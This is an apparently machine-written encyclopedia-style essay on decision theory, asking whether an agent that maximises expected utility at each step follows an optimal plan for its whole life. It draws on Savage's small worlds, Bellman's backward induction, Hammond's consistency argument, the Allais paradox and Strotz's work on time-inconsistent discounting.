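# Whether an expected-utility maximiser has an optimal plan for its whole life

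## The question and the concepts it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it weights the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, and chooses the available act with the highest total. The rule covers one choice at a time, but a life contains many choices, and the early ones determine which later ones arise. Since the 1950s statisticians, economists and philosophers have asked whether an agent who maximises expected utility at every step thereby follows a best course of action for its whole life, and whether such a course exists at all. The question also matters in moral philosophy. Act-consequentialists judge acts one at a time by their consequences, and it is not obvious whether, on their view, the best act must be part of a best life.

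### Expected utility

Suppose an act *a* has possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on up to oₙ. Let p₁ be the probability of o₁ if the agent does *a*, and let u(o₁) be the utility of that outcome, a number for how good it is. The expected utility of the act is then

EU(a) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian apply the formula to a choice between two charities. One would save a single patient for certain. The other would spend the same money giving 1,000 people an old drug that has a 1% chance of working for all of them and a 99% chance of working for none. If each life saved counts as one unit, the first charity is worth 1 and the second 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. An expected-utility maximiser gives to the second, even though the drug will most likely save nobody.

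Most outcomes can't be counted as easily as lives, so their utilities usually come from the agent's preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, then offer her lotteries between those two. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

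John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such a scale exists whenever the agent's preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two options (completeness). If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If an option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to her (continuity). Mixing each of two options with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change how she ranks them (independence). Several disputes about whole-life plans begin with an agent who violates one of these conditions.

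In the lottery the probabilities are given, but a mountaineer wondering about the weather has only her own estimate. In the version of the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, the probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. "Utility" need not mean pleasure or welfare. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian mention a man who cares about little except eating as many corn fritters as he can, and he can maximise expected utility just as well as a philanthropist can.

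### Fixed sequences and contingent plans

A table can represent a single choice, with a row for each act and a column for each way the world might be. For a series of choices, people usually use a decision tree, which shows the agent's successive choices and the chance events between them.

An agent can do A or B. Act B gives 6 units of utility for certain, with no further choices. Act A gives nothing immediately but leads to a red door and a blue door. One door hides 10 units and the other 0, with even odds as to which. Before the agent chooses a door, a lamp lights above the one with 10. In the decision tree, the branch for B ends immediately. The branch for A leads to a chance event, the lamp lighting above red or blue, and each outcome leads to a choice between the two doors.

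One way to list the agent's options for the whole of this short life is as fixed sequences. A fixed sequence is a list of acts that the agent does in order, whatever it learns on the way. There are three: B, A then red, and A then blue. The last two are each worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the best fixed sequence is B, which is worth 6.

The other way is to list contingent plans. A contingent plan is a rule for what to do in every situation the agent might reach; many authors call it a policy or a strategy. There are five:

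| Plan | 10 behind red | 10 behind blue | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, then red whatever the lamp shows | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| A, then blue whatever the lamp shows | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| A, then the lit door | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, then the unlit door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every fixed sequence appears in this table as a plan that ignores the lamp, so the best contingent plan can never be worse than the best fixed sequence. Here it is much better. The choice between the two lists also affects what the agent should do now, because an agent who compares only fixed sequences starts with B, while one who compares contingent plans starts with A.

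According to *Planning with Uncertainty*, from a textbook on artificial intelligence, an agent that is not omniscient cannot just plan a fixed series of steps, because it knows neither what will happen when it acts nor what it will observe. An agent that knows its surroundings completely can. In the teaching slides *Search with Uncertainty*, such an agent settles in advance on "Suck, Right, Suck" and follows the list blindly. Engineers call planning open-loop when the agent commits itself to a fixed sequence of actions, and closed-loop when later actions depend on observations. Open-loop planning is still used because it takes less computation. In *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, Kong and Indelman (2026) alternate between the two for problems in which the agent cannot observe everything, because solving such problems exactly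 is computationally infeasible.

So a maximiser's "full optimal sequence of actions" normally has to mean a contingent plan. The agent will end up doing one particular sequence, either A and red or A and blue, but nobody can tell which from the plan alone.

The value of a contingent plan depends on the agent's information. Boutilier (2002), in *CSC 384 Lecture Slides*, states that to carry out a policy, the agent must learn the outcome of every chance event that is followed by a choice, but need not learn the others. If the lamp is broken, the agent has to choose a door without knowing which is correct. Every plan that starts with A is then worth 5, so B is best. If the lamp works but indicates the correct door only with probability q, following it is worth 10q, which is more than B is worth when q is above 0.6.

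### Choosing at each step

The table ranks whole plans, but an agent partway through its life chooses single acts, and it can choose them in more than one way.

In step-by-step maximisation the agent chooses, at each moment, the act with the highest expected utility given what it now believes, including what it believes about its own later choices. At the start of the example it expects the lamp to light and expects to open the lit door, so it rates A at 10 and B at 6, and takes A. When the lamp lights above the blue door, it opens the blue door. Two separate maximising choices have carried out the best plan. (In a longer tree the agent would work out the last choices first and reason from there to the earlier ones, a method that decision theorists call folding back.)

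In myopic choice, the agent considers only the immediate payoff. B yields 6 now and A yields 0, so it takes B and never sees the doors. The same agent would refuse any painful medical test, even if the result would show doctors which treatment to use. *Sequential Decisions* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that information for later choices is often the only reason for an action. Nothing in the expected-utility formula favours myopia, because the outcomes of an act include whatever it makes possible later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "myopic" for a different failing, that of an agent who sets off on the path that now looks best without asking whether it will keep to that path.

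The clause about the agent's own later choices can change which act maximises expected utility. Suppose the agent doubts that it will follow the lamp. It assigns probability r to opening the lit door and otherwise expects to open a door at random. Act A is then worth 10r + 5(1 − r), or 5 + 5r, which exceeds 6 only when r is above 0.2. If r is below 0.2, the agent maximises expected utility by taking B, even though "A, then the lit door" is still the best plan in the table.

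### Act-consequentialism, objective and subjective

Consequentialists hold that the moral status of an act depends only on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines act-consequentialism as the claim that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than any incompatible act available to the agent on that occasion. The classic example is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which counts pleasure as the only good and pain as the only bad.

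Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, words the claim a little differently: an act is permissible if and only if, and ultimately because, no available alternative has a better outcome. On this wording, two acts that tie for first place are both permissible. Some outcomes may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. "Best" is then ambiguous. A plan might be best because it is at least as good as every other plan, or only in the weaker sense that no other plan is better. The two senses coincide if the agent can compare all the plans with one another. Otherwise, several plans may be best in the weaker sense and none in the stronger.

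Both wordings leave open how long an act can be. Posting a letter is an act, but a career, or everything a person does from now until death, may or may not be one. The argument that act-consequentialism needs a best life depends on whether such long courses of action count as acts.

There is also a choice between two kinds of consequences. In the objective form of the theory, rightness depends on the actual consequences of an act and its alternatives. In the subjective form it depends on the expected consequences, given the agent's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. On the objective view Alice acted wrongly, though some who hold it add that nobody should blame her. On the subjective view she did the right thing. *Consequentialism* (2020), an encyclopedia article on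 ethics, relates the two as end and means: the agent's goal is the best actual outcome, and choosing the best expected outcome is its way of pursuing that goal. (Usage varies. Some writers also call a theory objective when it goes by objective probabilities, whatever the agent's own evidence may be.)

The two forms apply the idea of a best life to different things. Suppose the lamp is broken and the 10 is behind the blue door. The course with the best actual consequences is a fixed sequence, A and then blue, which is worth 10, but the agent has no way to identify it. The course with the best expected consequences is B. If the lamp works, the subjectively best course is a contingent plan, while the objectively best one is still A and then blue. Having an objectively best course in this sense depends on there being a fact about what each act would lead to. PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective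 Consequentialism* points out that if the world is not deterministic, there may be only a probability distribution over the outcomes an act might have.

Most consequentialists do not require people to do these calculations before acting. Their principle is meant as a standard for what makes acts right, and it leaves open which habits or rules of thumb will meet that standard most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to golf, where shots obey the laws of physics although golfers do not compute the forces. Bentham did not expect people to use his calculus before every moral judgment. A best life that nobody could identify might therefore still serve as a standard, even if it could not guide anyone's choices.

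### Four questions about a whole life

The question of an optimal life plan divides into four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

An optimal plan **exists** if some available plan is at least as good as every other. When a table lists the values of five plans, we can pick one with the highest value. A real agent may have infinitely many plans, or plans whose values it cannot compare, so it may have no optimal plan.

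**Agreement** concerns whether an agent who maximises step by step carries out the best plan, if one exists. The agent who trusted itself to follow the lamp carried out the best plan, but the proud one took B.

**Knowledge.** Could anyone find out which plan is best? The number of plans grows very fast with the number of signals an agent might receive. An agent who sees ten yes-or-no signals before choosing between two doors could see 1,024 different combinations. A rule picks a door for each combination, so there are 2 to the power 1,024 possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. The consequences of each rule may also last for centuries.

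Whether it is informative to describe an agent as following its optimal plan depends largely on what preferences are. An observer who sees the agent take B, and is free to choose the agent's utilities and beliefs afterwards, can make B come out as optimal. For example, the observer can suppose that the agent is myopic, distrusts the lamp, or has little use for what lies behind the doors. Some economists treat preferences as only a record of what an agent chooses or would choose, while most philosophers take them to be judgments that explain the choices.

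## Life as a single decision: the finite case, from 1954

### One decision, how to live

Leonard Savage built his theory of subjective probability around an extreme idealisation of human life. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) supposed that "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life". He must decide how to live, and in principle he might do so once and for all. In a footnote, Savage adds that the idea applies to anyone mature enough to choose a policy for the rest of his life, not to new-born babies.

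Savage defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state the world might be in. His example is a cook making an omelette, with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. To include later decisions, such as what to have for breakfast if the omelette is spoiled, Savage replaces "break it into the bowl" with several acts. One is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if it is rotten, and another is to break it into the bowl and take the family to a restaurant if it is rotten. Each of these acts is a contingent plan, and rewriting every chain of decisions in this way leaves a single choice among plans.

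This idea had a practical use in statistics. Savage complained that most experimenters gathered their data first and then asked a statistician what to conclude from it. He thought they should choose the experiment and the method of analysis as a single plan.

Proving that an agent with finitely many plans has a best one requires only two assumptions: the agent can compare any two plans, and its preferences are transitive. There is then at least one plan to which it prefers no other. Savage proves this as the first theorem of his book.

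Finding that plan is a separate problem. Savage sums up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposite approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". A person who followed the first proverb to its logical extreme would survey every conceivable policy for the rest of his life, in its smallest details, and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come anywhere near doing it, not because the person might regret the policy later if things turned out badly. We can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

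A best plan can exist even if nobody can find it. The economist Peter Hammond makes this point about ethics in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), using the example of chess. He recalls that Ernst Zermelo's theory of 1913 shows that each player has an optimal strategy, which specifies a move for every possible position, yet it is inconceivable that anyone could work it out. Savage's complaint about life policies likewise concerns whether anyone can know the best plan, not whether one exists.

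Savage therefore turned to what he called small worlds. He thought people could deal with decisions as they arise by picking out problems limited enough to think through before acting, such as what to do with an egg. He had no rules for picking out these problems and thought that it might always take judgment and experience. He hoped that some of these small decisions have the same structure as the single decision about a whole life.

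### Folding back a finite tree

Savage's idealised person chooses a complete plan at the start, whereas actual people choose as they go along. The mathematician Richard Bellman connected the two. In *Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1957) gave that name to the theory of decision processes with many stages. He looked for the best decision at each stage, given the situation at that stage, while earlier methods looked for the whole series of choices at once. His principle of optimality, which he had already published in 1954, is that whatever the initial situation and first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are optimal for the situation that results.

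For a finite decision tree we can prove that this method finds a best plan. We give every point n of the tree a value V(n), beginning with the ends, where nothing more will happen, and working back:

- If n is an end, V(n) is the utility of the whole history that leads to it.
- If n is a chance point, V(n) = p₁·V(n₁) + … + pₖ·V(nₖ). Here n₁ to nₖ are the points that may come next, and p₁ to pₖ are their probabilities given that the agent has reached n.
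- If n is a choice point, V(n) is the largest of the values V(n₁), …, V(nₖ) of the points to which the agent can move.

The folded-back plan is to move, at every choice point, to a next point with the largest value. The claim is that this plan has an expected utility of V(n) from any point n, and that no plan has a higher expected utility from that point.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps in the longest path from n to an end. If that number is zero, n is an end, and the claim is true because there is nothing left to choose. Now suppose the claim is true wherever fewer than h steps remain, and let n be a point with h steps remaining. The claim then holds at every point that can follow n.

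If n is a chance point, a plan from n consists of one plan for each branch. If these plans have expected utilities e₁, …, eₖ, the whole plan has expected utility p₁·e₁ + … + pₖ·eₖ. Each eᵢ is at most V(nᵢ), so the total is at most V(n). The folded-back plan has expected utility V(nᵢ) on every branch, so its total is V(n).

If n is a choice point, a plan moves to some nᵢ and then obtains eᵢ, which is at most V(nᵢ), which in turn is at most V(n). The folded-back plan moves to a point with the largest value and obtains exactly that. Either way the claim holds for h steps, and therefore for any number, including the number that remain at the start. ∎

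In the two-door example, opening the lit door yields 10 whichever lamp lights, so A is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. B is worth 6, so the plan found by folding back is to choose A and then open the lit door.

We already knew that a finite list of plans has a best member. The proof shows that an agent who maximises step by step carries out a best plan for the whole tree, even without drawing it up beforehand. At each choice point, an agent who expects to choose well from then on values each option at V(nᵢ), and so makes a move that belongs to a best plan. The rest of that plan is still best at every point the agent reaches.

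Folding back also requires far less computation. With ten yes-or-no signals and two doors, the agent compares two doors in each of 1,024 situations, instead of comparing 2 to the power 1,024 rules. But a human life has too many situations to work through even this way, so Savage's complaint still applies.

Two options may tie for the largest value, and then there are several best plans. Ties do no harm here. The tied options have the same value, so whichever the agent will take, the values of the earlier points stay the same, and an agent who switches halfway from one best plan to another loses nothing in expectation. (As Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, puts it, the theory prescribes a single class of equally good strategies.)

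If an "optimal" policy is just a plan with the highest expected utility at the start, Bellman's principle holds only from points that the plan has a positive probability of reaching. Suppose a woman is right to turn down a job and is certain to do so. Her plan may also say how she would behave at work if she somehow accepted. Whether it has her behave sensibly or foolishly there makes no difference to its expected utility at the start, because she will never carry out that part. The folded-back plan, however, continues well from every point, including those it will never reach.

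### What the proof assumes

The result depends on eight conditions.

1. The tree is finite. The induction begins at the ends, and a life without an end would give it nowhere to begin. A single choice with infinitely many options can also go wrong. Savage asks which income you would choose if you could have any amount below $100,000 a year, ignoring the fact that pennies are indivisible.
2. The agent has one utility function, which never changes and which applies to whole histories. If its tastes changed halfway through, its later choices would maximise something other than what it valued at the start. Because the function applies to whole histories, the past can still count. Whether the agent kept a promise, for instance, can affect the utility of an end that comes years later.
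3. The agent updates its beliefs by conditioning on its evidence. When it reaches a point, its probabilities for what comes next must be those that it assigned at the start to the same events on the supposition that it would get there.
4. It has a perfect memory. In the step for chance points, the agent has a separate plan for each branch. Someone who will have forgotten a warning by the time it matters cannot follow one plan for the case in which she received it and another for the case in which she didn't.
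5. Chance events depend on the agent's plan only through its acts. Suppose an employer can read applicants' intentions, and offers jobs only to those who plan to stay. The probability of an offer then varies with what the applicant plans to do after the offer, and p₁ to pₖ are no longer the same for all plans.
6. The agent correctly expects that its later choices will be good ones. In the two-door example, an agent that strongly doubted it would follow the lamp took B and missed the best plan.
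7. The agent knows the tree in full.
8. Its probabilities are precise, so that each plan has one expected utility.

In a finite decision tree, if every plan has a definite expected utility, some plan has the highest, even when the agent is forgetful or an employer can read minds. But folding back, which means working backwards from the last choices, may fail to find that plan, or the agent may be unwilling to do what it requires.

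An agent can meet the seventh condition without knowing what its acts will lead to. Savage's cook, for example, may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage then replaces the original two states of the world, a good egg and a rotten one, with four, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. This works only for possibilities the agent has thought of, so the condition still requires the agent to have thought of them all.

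The economist Ken Binmore thinks that these unforeseen possibilities undermine the theory outside small worlds. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) stresses that Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another. In a small world, she can imagine everything she might learn, ask herself what she would then believe, and adjust her opinions until they fit together. It would then be irrational to depart from them when the evidence comes in. In a large world, she can't do this. When something happens whose implications she never explored, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may end up with beliefs she could not have reached by conditioning her old ones on evidence. Binmore accuses modern Bayesians of ignoring this and treating every world as small. *Making decisions in large worlds*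 adds that Savage tried to develop different ideas for large worlds in the second half of his book, and that those who know of this attempt usually judge it a failure.

Binmore reads Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous" as a judgement against applying the theory to large worlds at all. Savage was writing about the labour of choosing a policy for life, and he goes on to call "Look before you leap" the proper subject of his discussion. But Binmore's point doesn't depend on his reading of Savage. If an agent's beliefs can change in ways it never provided for, conditions 3 and 7 both fail, and the plan that was best at the start may no longer be best after such a change.

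The eighth condition fails when an agent has no reason to settle on one probability. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) describes a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs were ten feet high, one cupcake broke, which the client will tolerate. If they were fifteen feet high, ten broke, which the client won't. Carrying on has a utility of 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second, opening the container to check has 5,001 or −4,999, and going back for new cupcakes has 0 in both. If the two heights are equally likely, checking has the highest expected utility. If the probability of fifteen feet is 0.51, going back is best, and if the probability of ten feet is 0.51, carrying on is best. A robot that has no idea how high the stairs were has no reason to choose one of these probabilities,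 so it can't assign a single value to this point of the tree.

Evidence may not help such an agent as much as one would expect. Suppose the robot keeps two probability functions, one for each height, and conditions each of them on what it learns. A passer-by truthfully reports that the first 990 cupcakes are intact, which is much more likely if only one is broken than if ten are. The first function still assigns probability 1 to one cupcake being broken, the second still assigns probability 1 to ten being broken, and nothing in the pair shows that the second has become less credible. Halpern and Leung fix this by attaching weights to the functions, but their approach requires a different decision rule.

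### From consistent choice to expected utility

The induction shows that the choices of an agent who maximises expected utility fit together over time. In 1988 Hammond argued the converse, that only an agent who maximises expected utility makes choices that fit together in every finite tree.

Hammond considers a rule that names one or more acceptable moves at every choice point of a tree. He imposes three conditions on it. The rule must cover every logically possible finite tree. It must be consistent, so that it recommends the same moves at a point whether that point is treated as part of the original tree or as the start of a new one. And if the same probability distributions over consequences are attainable in two trees, following the rule must result in the same distributions in both. He calls this last condition consequentialism. It goes beyond the moral view of the same name because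 it also makes the shape of a tree irrelevant.

A small decision tree shows how these conditions lead to the independence condition of expected utility theory. Let p, q and r be any three lotteries. The agent gets r with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it must choose between p and q. By consistency, it makes the same choice there as it would if offered p or q directly. By consequentialism, the outcome must match a direct choice between the mixtures αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. The agent therefore prefers p to q if and only if it prefers the first mixture to the second. Hammond shows that the three conditions also give the agent a complete and transitive ordering of lotteries.

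These three conditions do not quite imply expected-utility maximisation. Someone might care first about making the best outcome as probable as possible and use the probability of the second-best only to break ties. She would satisfy all three conditions, though no utility function represents her preferences. Hammond excludes her with a fourth condition, continuity. If a move is acceptable in every one of a series of trees whose probabilities approach certain limits, it must also be acceptable in the tree with those limiting probabilities. An agent who satisfies all four conditions must maximise expected utility.

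Completeness follows easily in this result, because the rule must always name at least one acceptable move. Grilo (2026) summarised the theorem in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, and Anthony DiGiovanni replied that it concerns only how we can represent an agent's behaviour. If the rule accepts two options, they count as equally good in the theorem, but an agent who found them incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave in the same way.

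Hammond regards his consistency condition as almost a tautology. An agent who has reached a point in a decision tree faces only what remains of the tree, so an earlier recommendation that conflicts with the present one has no force. If an earlier resolution matters ethically, he says, it belongs in the description of the consequences. He is also willing to define consequences so broadly that consequentialism becomes a tautology too, but the theorem then rules out less. If the consequences of a choice include how the agent came to face it, two trees that offer the same money in the same circumstances may differ in their consequences, and an agent may treat them differently without violating the theorem's conditions.

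The most discussed test of such arguments comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky 1 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Safe 2 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky 2 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Safe 1 to Risky 1 but prefer Risky 2 to Safe 2. No expected-utility maximiser who cares only about the money can have both preferences, because the two pairs differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and the two options in each pair pay the same on those tickets. Binmore recounts that Savage's answers were also inconsistent when he met Allais in Paris, and that Savage revised them once somebody pointed this out.

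In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks what is wrong with someone who has the common preferences and doesn't revise them. She calls this agent Frieda. Frieda learns whether the ticket is among the first 89 before she has to choose. If it isn't, she faces the same choice in both problems, between a certain million and ten chances in eleven of five million. If she then prefers the certain million, she will end up with Safe 2 in the second problem, although she preferred Risky 2 at the start.

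Hammond's argument against Frieda combines two demands. The first, which Thoma calls sophistication, is that an agent predict her later choices and then take the prospect she most prefers among those still open. The second is that she end up with the prospect she would have picked had she chosen a whole course of action at the start. Thoma objects that each demand makes sense only under a different view of the agent's ends. If Frieda's ends are given by her preferences among the prospects still open to her, she is right to take the million, and it no longer matters that she once preferred a different lottery. If they are given by her preferences among the lotteries available at the beginning, including risks that have since passed, she should gamble. Neither view gives her a reason to meet both demands. If both sets of preferences count, she has a reason to look for a compromise between them,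 but not to acquire new preferences that remove the conflict.

Thoma thinks that anyone who wants to defend general principles of choice should instead say that neither set defines Frieda's ends, and that only outcomes matter to her. If attitudes to prospects were ends in themselves, someone with a strong enough taste for certainty could rationally choose a guaranteed bad result over a gamble that would turn out better whatever happened. The view also supports a sharper complaint against Frieda, that she would pay to bind herself to the gamble in advance and so accept a sure loss. But Thoma argues that on this view Frieda can avoid the loss without giving up her preferences, so she still isn't forced to maximise expected utility.

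None of this affects the induction proof, which begins with an agent who already maximises expected utility. Thoma objects to using agreement as a reason to become such an agent. Maximising expected utility is one good way to make a life's choices fit together, but Hammond's argument doesn't establish that every rational person must choose that way.

### Why a small world can stand in for a large one

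Savage's retreat to small worlds leaves him to explain why the answer to a small problem should agree with the answer to the large one, if the real decision is how to live. He illustrates the difficulty with Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Although these look like three sure things, how much Jones would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if a relative fell ill and he needed the money. In Savage's terms, each "consequence" in the small world is an uncertain act in the grand one.

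Expected utility theory can deal with this because replacing several outcomes with their probability-weighted average leaves the overall expected utility unchanged. Suppose a gamble pays 0, 1 or 2 units of utility, with a probability of 1/3 each. Its expected utility is 1. If we treat the two lower outcomes as one outcome with a probability of 2/3 and a utility of ½, their average, the expected utility is 2/3 × ½ + 1/3 × 2, which is again 1. Jones can likewise treat "having the convertible" as one outcome, provided that its utility is the expected utility of everything that might follow. Folding back relies on the same property when it replaces everything beyond n with the single number V(n).

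Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, call this property partition invariance and note that expected utility theory has it when formulated appropriately. They cite the philosopher James Joyce, who, according to *Savage, Leonard James*, achieved Savage's aim of calculating with summary small worlds instead of grand ones. Savage had recognised that some small worlds would not work, because the probabilities that fit a person's choices in them might differ from those of the grand world.

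Thoma and Weisberg contrast this with the risk-weighted expected utility theory that Lara Buchak proposed in 2013, partly to accommodate the common preferences in Allais's problem. Her formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability p of doing at least that well. An expected-utility maximiser uses p itself as the weight, while a cautious agent uses something smaller, such as p². For the gamble over 0, 1 and 2, this gives (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If we lump the two lower outcomes together, their risk-weighted value is (½)² = ¼, and the value of the whole gamble becomes ¼ + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. The gamble's value therefore depends on how finely we describe it. Buchak accepts this and concludes that an agent should apply the theory only to final outcomes, which specify everything the agent cares about.

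An agent who follows this advice faces Savage's grand decision whenever it makes a choice. Thoma and Weisberg calculate what happens to Allais's lotteries there. They give $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2, as Buchak does. A million dollars, however, doesn't guarantee a life of utility 1, since illness, lawsuits and luck will still intervene. They therefore replace each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting by p² then gives these values:

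| | Prizes as final outcomes | Prizes as part of a life |
|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| Risky 1 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| Safe 2 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| Risky 2 | 0.02 | −0.073 |

The first column reproduces the common preferences. In the second column, the cautious agent prefers the risky option both times, just as an expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would. The million was attractive because it was certain, but taking it doesn't make the outcome of a whole life certain.

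The result depends on the standard deviation and the weighting function. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and weights of p to the power 2.05, the model reproduces the common preferences. But Thoma and Weisberg point out that such an agent would have to be certain, to about twenty decimal places, that bad luck will not do it as much harm as a million dollars would do it good. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they found no power of p that reproduces the preferences. They also tried narrower curves for the larger prizes, since rich people have more protection against misfortune, but only very specific combinations worked. They concede that other weighting functions, or a more realistic model of a life, might do better.

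In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma reaches a similar conclusion by looking at repeated choices. A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson refused a bet with even chances of winning $200 and losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred of them. Buchak's theory seems to explain both answers. If he values money linearly and has the risk function p², one bet is worth −$25 to him and the hundred together are worth about $4,005, against an expected gain of $5,000. But people face small risks all their lives. If he sees today's bet as part of that long series, and can stick to a plan for the whole series, Buchak's theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory, and he no longer has a reason to refuse the single bet.

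A defender of Buchak's theory could let agents decide where a decision problem ends. Edward McClennen, another critic of expected utility theory, held that whatever lies beyond the horizon an agent sets is irrelevant to its evaluation. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the theory's advice would then depend on how the agent framed its choice. They add that, on assumptions Buchak finds plausible, her theory and expected utility theory recommend nearly the same choices to someone who considers everything. So even if Buchak's theory is correct, a person who can't consider everything, but wants the answer she would reach if she could, does better to maximise expected utility in the small world she does consider.

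## When the best plan contains steps the agent will not want to take, from 1955

An expected-utility maximiser in a finite decision tree carries out a best plan by choosing well at each step, as long as its tastes stay the same, its memory is good, and the world responds only to its acts. Soon after Savage's book, economists began to study cases where one of these conditions fails, and philosophers later added their own. In all of these cases, some plan is best at the start and the agent can identify it, but when the agent reaches a certain step of that plan, a different act looks better.

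### A bias towards the present

Suppose an agent counts utility it gets today at full value and utility it will get on any later day at half. It can take 10 units on day 2, or wait and take 15 on day 3. On day 1, the 10 units are worth 5 to it and the 15 are worth 7.5, so it plans to wait. On day 2, the 10 units count in full while the 15 are still worth 7.5, so it takes the 10, even though it has learned nothing new since day 1.

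In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Strotz worked out when this happens. He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and gives each future moment a weight λ(t), where t is its distance from the present. The best plan divides the stock so that a little more consumption would add the same weighted utility at every moment. When the person reconsiders later, every remaining moment is closer and may have a new weight. The old plan is still best if all these weights have changed in the same proportion. Strotz showed that this is guaranteed only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, meaning that the person discounts the future at a constant rate.

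The agent in the example gives weights of 1, ½ and ½ to today, tomorrow and the day after. On day 1 it weights days 2 and 3 equally, but on day 2 it gives day 3 half the weight of day 2. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, it would value the two options at 5 and 3.75 on day 1 and at 10 and 7.5 on day 2, so it would plan to take the 10 and then do so.

An agent can care more about some dates than others and still keep to its plan. Strotz looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September. If he cares about that date because it is his birthday, its importance stays the same as it approaches, and so does his plan. Its importance would grow if it depended on how far away the date was. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, allows a similar freedom to artificial agents that learn from rewards. Their discount may depend on their situation and their act, and may even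 give later rewards extra weight for a while. But Pitis requires dynamic consistency, which means that if an agent prefers an act followed by one plan to the same act followed by another, it must still prefer the first plan once it has done the act. The agent that halves the future violates this requirement as soon as it has waited for a day.

Now suppose this agent has a third option, 6 units on day 1, which would rule out the other two. What it does depends on how it deals with its own future choices.

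| Type of agent | What it does | What it receives | Value on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses the 6, meaning to wait for day 3, then takes the 10 | 10 on day 2 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would take the 10, so takes the 6 | 6 on day 1 | 6 |
| Resolute | Refuses the 6 and waits, as planned | 15 on day 3 | 7.5 |

A naive agent starts on the plan that now looks best without asking whether it will carry the plan out. Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out because it has adopted it, even where it would choose differently if it came to the same options afresh. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this third approach in *Rationality and Dynamic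 Choice* (1990).

A sophisticated agent might also restrict its own options. In the example, it would give up to 1.5 units on day 1 for a lock that kept it from taking the 10, because the lock would raise the value of its prospects from 6 to 7.5. Strotz cites savings schemes with poor rates of return, and admits that he has his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could use the interest. He thinks people would bind themselves far more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are not sure, they will also give something up to keep their options open.

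The table suggests an argument for being resolute, because the sophisticated agent does worse than the resolute one by the standards of both days. By the standards of day 1, it gets 6 against 7.5. On day 2, it has nothing left to look forward to, while the resolute agent has a prospect worth 7.5. McClennen's case for resolute choice draws on losses of this kind. But once day 2 arrives, the 6 units are gone whatever the agent does, and it must choose between 10 units now and a prospect worth 7.5. On Hammond's view, yesterday's resolution counts only if the agent values keeping it, and then an ordinary maximiser would wait too. McClennen makes the more controversial claim that the plan gives the agent a reason to wait even if it does not value keeping resolutions.

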